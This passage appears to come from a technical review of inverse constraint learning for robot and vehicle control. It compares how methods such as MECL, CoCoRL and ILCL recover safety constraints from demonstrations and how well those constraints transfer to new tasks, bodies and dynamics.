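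This proof assumes that both policies are exactly optimal and unique, that the classifier is perfect and can represent any function, and that the entropy bonus spreads visits over the entire safe region. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, but note that demonstrations from many tasks can replace a single highly random expert if together they cover the safe states.

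Coverage also depends on where the policies start. A car that starts at rest 50 m from the wall and accelerates at no more than 3 m/s² reaches at most about 17 m/s before it hits the wall. Neither policy can then visit the state "10 m away at 30 m/s", so the ratio is 0/0 and the theorem's formula is undefined there, even though the state belongs to the tube.

The theorem depends on how the algorithm identifies unsafe states. Before the unconstrained learner hits the wall, it passes through many states in the tube, and the classifier marks them all as unsafe because the expert never visited them. A method that looks for the smallest adequate constraint, such as Scobee and Sastry's, need not mark them all, since forbidding the wall is enough to make a competent planner brake in time. The lemma applies to any method that learns from safe, optimal demonstrations, but the conclusion that ICL recovers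 the tube applies to methods that work like this classifier.

### Experiments with two cars

Qadri and colleagues tested their claim with Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm. A simulated car must drive between various points without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading, and gusts of up to 0.6 along each axis push it.

| | Agile car | Less agile car |
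|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to heading | −0.9 to 2.1 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
| Maximum turning rate | 1.5 radians/s | 0.7 radians/s |
| Time for a quarter turn | 1.0 s | 2.2 s |

If the less agile car faces the obstacle at close range, it can reverse at only 0.1 while a gust pushes it forwards at up to 0.6, and turning away takes more than two seconds. Its tube is therefore much larger than the obstacle. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, so its tube is only slightly larger than the obstacle.

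Qadri and colleagues computed both tubes numerically on a grid with 200 points per dimension, or 8 million states. They then trained a constraint network for each car on about 200 demonstrations and marked every state where its output, which ranges from −1 to 1, exceeded 0.6. The learned regions resemble the computed tubes, and the region for the less agile car is visibly larger.

The pictures support the claim better than the scores do. Qadri and colleagues plot accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), averaged over three seeds, as evidence that the networks approximate the tubes. But according to the caption, these scores compare the networks with the true failure set. If the caption is correct, high scores would mean that the networks had recovered something close to the obstacle, which would count against the claim for the less agile car. Scores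 against both regions would show which one the networks match more closely.

The agile car may explain why earlier experiments did not reveal the difference between the tube and the failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that the ICL literature commonly uses agile systems, which can turn away or stop almost at once. For these systems the two are practically the same, so a learner that recovers one appears to have recovered the other.

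Zhang and colleagues get a similar effect in their mazes for a different reason. They score the learned region at zero velocity, where a point mass outside the obstacle can stay where it is. At its top speed of about 0.67 along an axis, the point mass needs roughly 0.095 units to stop, or seven to eight cells of the scoring grid. A test at that speed would show which region the learner had found.

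### Which region should count as the truth

Which set to recover depends on what the constraint is for. A safety filter for the car that produced the demonstrations needs the tube, because a warning given only when the car reaches the wall is too late to prevent a crash. Mapping obstacles for other vehicles requires the failure set, because the tube also depends on the first car's brakes.

If the learned region will be used on the same car, experimenters can avoid choosing between the wall and the tube by computing all states from which the car cannot avoid entering the learned region, then comparing the result with the true tube. This step adds the states from which the car cannot stop in time if the learner recovered only the wall, but adds nothing if it recovered the tube, since a car that cannot avoid the tube is already in it. Any learned region that contains the wall and lies within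 the tube therefore gets a perfect score. Marking states outside the tube as unsafe or missing parts of the wall still reduces the score.

This calculation is feasible for a car with three state components but not for an Ant with 113. For the Ant, experimenters could test individual states by starting the robot in them and letting the best available controllers try to avoid failure. If any controller succeeds, the state is outside the tube, but if they all fail, it may still be outside, since a better controller might have succeeded.

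To recover the failure set itself, experimenters can restrict which variables the constraint may depend on. A learned constraint that uses the car's position but not its speed cannot represent the tube. Demonstrations in which the car creeps up to the wall show that positions close to it are allowed, so only the wall remains forbidden. In Qiu and colleagues' vehicle tests, the obstacle constraints depend only on position. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints on features that do not depend on the dynamics. This approach requires knowing in advance which variables matter, and a position-only constraint could not represent a true speed limit.

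The expert's own safe set can also serve as the ground truth, as it does in Yang and Sibai's pendulum task. The pendulum fails when its state leaves a rectangle, but the expert's barrier function classifies only an ellipse covering about 46% of that rectangle as safe. With the control range used in the experiment, the pendulum could avoid failure from most of the remaining 54%. The ground-truth labels therefore reflect one controller's caution, and a correctly recovered tube would differ from them over much of the rectangle.

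### Finite data and imperfect experts

With a finite number of recordings, a perfect classifier would do worse than an imperfect one because it would forbid almost everything that the unconstrained learner visits. The expert's recorded frequency is zero at nearly every exact point of a continuous space. Kim and colleagues counter this with demonstrations of different tasks. The network also has to generalise from visited states to their neighbours, and its architecture and cut-off partly determine where the boundary falls.

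The learned region therefore tends to contain the part of the tube that the learner explores, plus safe states that the expert had no reason to visit, which is a weaker result than the theorem's equality. The distant areas in Yang and Sibai's experiment are an example. Qadri and colleagues also attribute their networks' errors to limited coverage, which they could not easily extend because every additional task requires training another policy.

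Cautious experts enlarge the region further. If the driver of the car with weak brakes never decelerates at more than 3 m/s², the recordings contain no states at 20 m/s closer than 67 m to the wall, although the car could stop in 40 m. The learner cannot determine whether the extra 27 m reflect the car's physical limits or the driver's comfort. More recordings of the same driver would make the estimate of 67 m more precise but no closer to 40 m.

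The recovered region can instead shrink by chance. Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst possible disturbance, but real gusts seldom push in the worst direction for long. An imperfect expert may therefore drive unharmed through a state from which the worst gusts would have caused a crash. The learner would then treat that unsafe state as allowed because it appears in a safe demonstration.

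None of this helps distinguish the wall from the tube, because the lemma holds even with unlimited data. The lemma does require a hard constraint and an expert who obeys it. Under a soft constraint, the two regions are no longer equivalent, because a budget for time spent inside the wall allows different behaviour from the same budget for time spent in the tube. Recordings that include a few crashes, with the moment of impact marked, could separate the regions directly. They would show the car with weak brakes 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, still more than a second from impact.

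## Transfer to new tasks, bodies and dynamics

Copying an expert's route is little help once the goal moves, but a learner that has recovered the constraint can plan a new route that respects it. A transfer test can therefore reveal errors that did not show up in the original task, such as the hole in the wall of the 7-by-7 grid.

Researchers can change the reward, the map, the body or the dynamics:

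- A new reward sends the agent to places the original expert had no reason to visit, so the constraint has to be right there too.
- A new map moves the obstacles. A constraint on fixed coordinates is then useless, but one on the distance to the nearest obstacle can still apply.
- A new body has different joints or motors, so the constraint can use only the measurements that both bodies share.
- New dynamics change what each action does. If the learned constraint is the set of states from which the first car could not stop, as Qadri and colleagues argue, it will be wrong for a car with different brakes.

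### From the Ant to other robots

Anwar and colleagues started with three tasks that involve no transfer. One was LapGridWorld, an 11-by-11 grid with a rectangular track, where the agent earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. The expert does clockwise laps, but an unconstrained agent earns more by repeatedly stepping on and off the same dollar tile. The other two were the Half-Cheetah and the Ant with the limit at X = −3.

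They measured reward in an environment where the first violation ends the episode, and violations per time step in one where the episode continues after a violation. On these tasks, MECL (their own method) and GACL matched the expert, but BC2L did not.

Anwar and colleagues then trained two other robots under the constraints learned on the Ant. One was an Ant with two legs disabled. The other was Point, a simple robot that earns reward for moving counterclockwise around a circle with a radius of 10. Point has none of the Ant's joints, so for this test they retrained the constraint networks on the Ant's X and Y coordinates alone.

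Only the robots trained under MECL's constraint reached the expert's level. Robots trained under GACL's and BC2L's constraints never broke the true limit, but they earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraint. The unconstrained robot stops earning reward at its first violation, so a robot that earns even less is hardly doing its task. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both baselines forbid too much. They plot these results as training curves over five seeds and give no final scores, so the size of the differences is hard to state.

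GACL may have failed partly because the transfer tests used its network differently. On the original tasks, $\log\zeta$ was added to the reward, but the transfer tests used $1-\zeta$ as a cost with a budget of zero. If the discriminator is undecided and outputs 0.5 everywhere, adding $\log\zeta$ gives the same penalty at every step, which hardly affects the choice of route, whereas a zero budget on $1-\zeta$ forbids every route. Either way, GACL had matched the expert without learning a constraint that another robot could use.

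Point tests the position of the learned limit better than the damaged Ant does. About 40% of Point's circle is behind X = −3, so a limit that is too lax leads to violations and one that is too strict removes more of the circle than necessary. The damaged Ant still earns reward for moving away from the origin in any direction, so if it can run forwards, it satisfies any limit behind it, as the healthy Ant did. Testing with the damaged Ant can therefore reveal a constraint that forbids running forwards, but not a limit in the wrong place.

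### Learning one constraint from several tasks

Kim and colleagues attribute overly broad constraints to learning from a single task. An expert doing one task visits few states, and a method that compares the expert with a learner exploring everywhere tends to forbid every state the expert didn't visit, which blocks most new tasks.

Kim and colleagues address this problem by learning one constraint from experts with different goals. The constraint has to allow what every expert did, so it cannot block a corridor that any of them used. They tested this in a maze with permeable walls, where an ant-like robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step spent inside a wall. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal in the rightmost column and two possible starting points. They drew the learned map by sampling 100,000 points in each cell, averaging the network's outputs and applying a cut-off of 0.5.

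A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, while a network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks did not work, and neither did taking their maximum. A likely reason is that each network marks as a wall whatever its own expert avoided. If only one expert uses a corridor, the other nine networks mark it as a wall, and the average of 0.9 is far above the cut-off.

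The policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks after one round of learning, but the map of the walls took more rounds to learn. Stopping when the behaviour matched would have produced a worse constraint.

Kim and colleagues also found cases where a single task was enough. They restricted the constraint to a linear function of the Ant's velocity or position, and after ten rounds the learned constraint differed from the true one by 0.006 for velocity and 0.000 for position. In these tasks, the reward pushes the robot against the limit and the learner is given the constraint's form. With noisy experts, the learned constraint no longer matched the true one exactly, but the policy still earned more than the expert and was just as safe.

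The maze experiment trains on all ten tasks, so it does not fully test transfer. One could train on nine tasks and test on the tenth, but this would be demanding, because if only one expert uses a corridor, leaving out that expert's task removes the only evidence that the corridor is open.

For new tasks, Kim and colleagues offer a theorem instead. If the training tasks are a large enough random sample from some distribution, a policy trained under the learned constraint will be almost as safe and as rewarding as the expert, on average over new tasks from the same distribution. A simplified version of the argument gives an idea of how many tasks this takes. Suppose that the learner chooses among 1,000 candidate constraints, and that a candidate is bad if it would rule out the expert's behaviour on more than 10% of new tasks. A bad candidate is compatible with the experts on all $K$ training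 tasks with a probability of at most $0.9^K$. The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most

$$1000\times 0.9^{K},$$

which falls below 5% at 94 tasks. This covers only constraints that are too broad, and a neural network can represent far more than 1,000 constraints. The result also gives no protection if the new task comes from elsewhere, such as a goal in the leftmost column.

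### Staying between the demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* takes a more cautious approach. Its method, CoCoRL, summarises each expert policy $\pi_i$ by a list of numbers $f(\pi_i)$, the discounted totals of features such as speed or visits to a certain cell. It assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two policies stay within a cost limit, so does any policy whose totals lie between theirs. CoCoRL therefore allows the policies in the set

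$$S=\Big\{\pi:\ f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i f(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\Big\},$$

which is the convex hull of the $k$ demonstrations. Every policy in this set is safe, and no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

This safety can reduce reward. Suppose the true limit on average speed is 40 m/s, and the recorded drivers averaged between 20 and 30 m/s. If a new task rewards speed, CoCoRL will average only 30 m/s. One more demonstration at 40 m/s would let it average 40. Adding safe demonstrations can only enlarge the set, so the reward tends to rise while the policy stays safe.

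The researchers tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent may visit only a limited number of times. They computed the policies exactly with linear programming, so poor training cannot explain the results. Across 100 seeds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. Three baselines based on inverse reinforcement learning, which learn rewards or penalties instead of constraints, violated the limits even without transfer.

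A fourth baseline stores the experts' policies and, for each new reward, picks the policy that earns the most. With new goals on the same grid, it scored exactly the same as CoCoRL. This is because, if the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, its highest value over a convex hull is always reached at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. Changing only the reward therefore did not distinguish learning a constraint from copying the experts' behaviour.

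The copied policies became unsafe when the dynamics changed. The experts' grid replaced 20% of moves with random ones, while the test grid had no random moves. The policies became unsafe possibly because a policy that heads for a restricted cell reaches it more often without random moves. CoCoRL kept its limits on the totals and computed a new policy that met them under the new dynamics.

The researchers repeated these tests at a simulated road intersection. In one test, they learned constraints from demonstrations of left and right turns, then rewarded going straight. In the other, they replaced very defensive surrounding drivers with very aggressive ones. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL achieved high reward with low constraint violations. The stored policies did much worse on the new task and became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

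The result on going straight is puzzling because the rewards in this simulator are also weighted sums of the features. If CoCoRL had stayed within the hull of all the features, it could not have beaten the best stored policy. It apparently left some features unrestricted, perhaps through a step that handles features that do not vary across the demonstrations. The researchers tested the policies it found and confirmed that they were safe, but the guarantee may not cover them.

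When the optimiser found no policy within the safe set, CoCoRL fell back on a controller that stops before the intersection and earns zero reward. This counts as a success in the violation rate, so the researchers plot how often it happened next to the violations.

### A penalty that does not carry over

At the intersection, the baselines that learned a penalty broke the constraints much more often when the reward changed. The researchers suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size. They also prove that sometimes no shared penalty can explain the behavior of two experts, even if both rewards are known.

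Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and may take the risky one at most half of the time on average. In one task, the risky action earns 1 more than the safe one, and in another it earns 2 more. The expert in each task takes the risky action exactly half of the time. A penalty on the risky action makes this optimal only if the two actions become equally good, so the penalty has to be 1 in the first task and 2 in the second, even though the constraint is the same in both.

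Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the shared cost a different weight in each task. The results at the intersection are evidence against reusing a fixed penalty, but they do not test Hugessen and colleagues' proposal to readjust the weight in a new task.

### Rules that depend on the past

Some rules depend on what has already happened. *ILCL* learns constraints in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one of its navigation tasks, the agent must always stay more than 0.2 from red regions. It must also stay more than 0.25 from blue regions until it has come within 0.08 of a green one. A genetic algorithm searches for a formula that the demonstrations satisfy and the learner's earlier trajectories violate. Constrained reinforcement learning then trains a policy under this formula, and the two steps alternate.

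The formulas refer to the distance to the nearest red, green or blue region, so they still make sense when the regions move. The researchers changed the settings as follows:

| Task | Training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, with two different rules | 20 demonstrations of 25 steps | 10 random maps with other regions, a workspace 1.5 times larger and 50 steps |
| Wiping a surface with a roller | 100 demonstrations | 4 wavy surfaces |
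| Inserting a peg into a shallow hole | 100 demonstrations with the hole tilted by up to 10° | Tilts of 45° and 90° in both directions |

For each new setting, they trained a new policy under the learned constraint and ran the policy 1,000 times. They repeated this for ten learned constraints per navigation rule and five for each of the other tasks.

The baselines were MECL; Kim and colleagues' method; a method that separates a transferable constraint from the task reward; and two hierarchical imitation methods, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL. In the original settings, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its highest rate was 32.5%, on the navigation task described above. In the new settings, every baseline violated the rules in more than 85.9% of episodes, except Hier-AIRL on wiping. Its rate there was modest because its roller often got stuck at the start, so it earned little reward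 and had little opportunity to break the rule.

The first three baselines assign a cost to the current state and action, so they cannot represent a rule that forbids a blue region until the agent has reached green, unless the state records whether it has done so. Their failures therefore come largely from the form of their constraints, and are weak evidence of how well they transfer a rule they can represent.

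ILCL violated the peg rule in 63.3% of episodes with new tilts. The researchers attribute this to counting violations per episode and to the policy training, which treats the formula as a soft constraint. To check the formulas separately from the policy, they took an example from each task, kept only trajectories that satisfied the learned formula, and counted how many of these broke the true rule.

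| Task | Share breaking the true rule | Reward relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, avoid blue until green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation, visit red, green and blue in order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg insertion | 11.2% | 0.95 |

On the peg task, most violations thus seem to come from policies that did not obey the learned formula, although the 11.2% is for one example and the 63.3% is for all the learned formulas. The check can detect a formula that allows too much but not one that forbids too much, so the reward matters here as well.

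Because the formulas are readable, the researchers could also compare them with the true rules. In the first navigation task, the learned distances were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, close to the true values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. They also moved a constraint learned in simulation to a real robot arm, which inserted a peg into holes tilted by 90°, 60° and −25° after up to four hours of further training for each. These demonstrations show that the constraint was usable, but the researchers reported no violation rate for them.

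### Which changes the tests cover

| Test | Reward | Map | Body | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues: Ant to Point | New | Same | New | New |
| Anwar and colleagues: Ant to damaged Ant | Same | Same | New | New |
| Kim and colleagues: maze | Ten goals, none held out | Same | Same | Same |
| CoCoRL: new goals, or going straight | New | Same | Same | Same |
| CoCoRL: no random moves, or aggressive drivers | Same distribution | Same | Same | New |
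| ILCL: simulated tasks | Same type of goal | New | Same | Mostly the same |
| ILCL: real robot arm | Same | New | New | New |

A new body also changes the dynamics, so the tests on other robots change at least two things at once. This makes success more impressive, but it also makes failure harder to explain. If Point had done badly under MECL's constraint, the cause could have been the new reward, the new body, or the reduction to two coordinates.

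Of the four kinds of transfer, a change in dynamics is the hardest for methods that learn from one expert. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* reports that its method generalises across dynamics, but the method needs known dynamics. Zhang and colleagues learn a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations and analyse how errors in it affect the recovered constraint. Their analysis covers the expert's own system, not a different robot that uses the constraint.

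Two papers study transfer for rewards, a problem similar to transfer for constraints. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that a learned reward can transfer if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different dynamics. Its method first cycles through the available dynamics, then requests demonstrations under those that would most reduce its uncertainty. The method has a guarantee for transfer to any dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (2026) trains on several pairings of dynamics and goals, then tests on a new pairing whose dynamics and goal each appeared in training.

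Varied dynamics should help constraint learning for the same reason that varied goals do. If cars with weak and strong brakes both contribute demonstrations, a shared constraint has to allow states from which only the car with strong brakes can stop, so the forbidden region shrinks towards the obstacle. The planner for the car with weak brakes then has to account for that car's braking distance. The held-out pairings in *ConTraIRL* would also suit constraint learning, since they change the setting without introducing a goal or vehicle the learner hasn't seen.

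### When a transfer score misleads

A new task may not expose errors in a learned constraint, because it may never bring the agent near the limit. If the limit learned for Half-Cheetah is −10 instead of −3, a new task with a goal at X = 50 will produce no violations, just as the original task did not. An over-broad constraint can look even safer, as GACL's and BC2L's did on Point. Poor policy training can make a good constraint look bad, as on ILCL's peg task.

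Training two more policies on the new task helps distinguish these cases. One is trained without a constraint and shows how strong the incentive to break the limit is. The other is trained with the true constraint and shows what the training algorithm can achieve when the constraint has no errors. The invented numbers below give the violation rate before the slash and the reward collected before the first violation after it.

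| Situation | No constraint | True constraint | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task stays away from the limit | 0% / 100 | 0% / 100 | 0% / 100 |
| The learned constraint is too broad | 90% / 20 | 2% / 80 | 0% / 10 |
| The learned constraint is too lax | 90% / 20 | 2% / 80 | 60% / 35 |
| The constraint is good but training is poor | 90% / 20 | 40% / 50 | 43% / 48 |

Without the first two columns, a violation rate of 43% looks like a bad constraint and one of 0% looks like a good one. The share of avoidable violations that the learned constraint prevents is

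$$\frac{V_{\text{none}}-V_{\text{learned}}}{V_{\text{none}}-V_{\text{true}}},$$

where $V$ is the violation rate of each policy. It is 0.94 in the last row and 0.34 for the constraint that is too lax. In the first row it is undefined, because there was nothing to prevent. The over-broad constraint scores slightly above 1, so the share needs a comparison of rewards beside it.

Anwar and colleagues could tell that the baselines' constraints were too broad because their transfer plots include both an expert and an unconstrained agent. On CoCoRL's grids, the reward is given as a fraction of what the best safe policy earns, so any value above 1 implies a violation. CoCoRL's stored policies are also a useful control. If they do as well on a new task as the policy trained under the learned constraint, the task has not distinguished recovering the constraint from copying behavior.

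The number of learned constraints also limits what a test can show. ILCL's navigation results use 100,000 trajectories per rule, but these come from only ten learned constraints. The benchmark has a similarly small sample, with five trained policies per method.

A transfer test with well-chosen tasks can also measure where the learned limit lies. Suppose the Half-Cheetah has to fetch a coin at X = −2.5 in one task, and in another it would have to cross the true limit of X = −3 to reach a coin at X = −3.5. A robot with a learned limit of −0.5 leaves both coins, and one with a limit of −10 takes both. The robot takes the first coin and leaves the second only if its learned limit is between −3.5 and −2.5. Moving the coins closer to −3 narrows that range.
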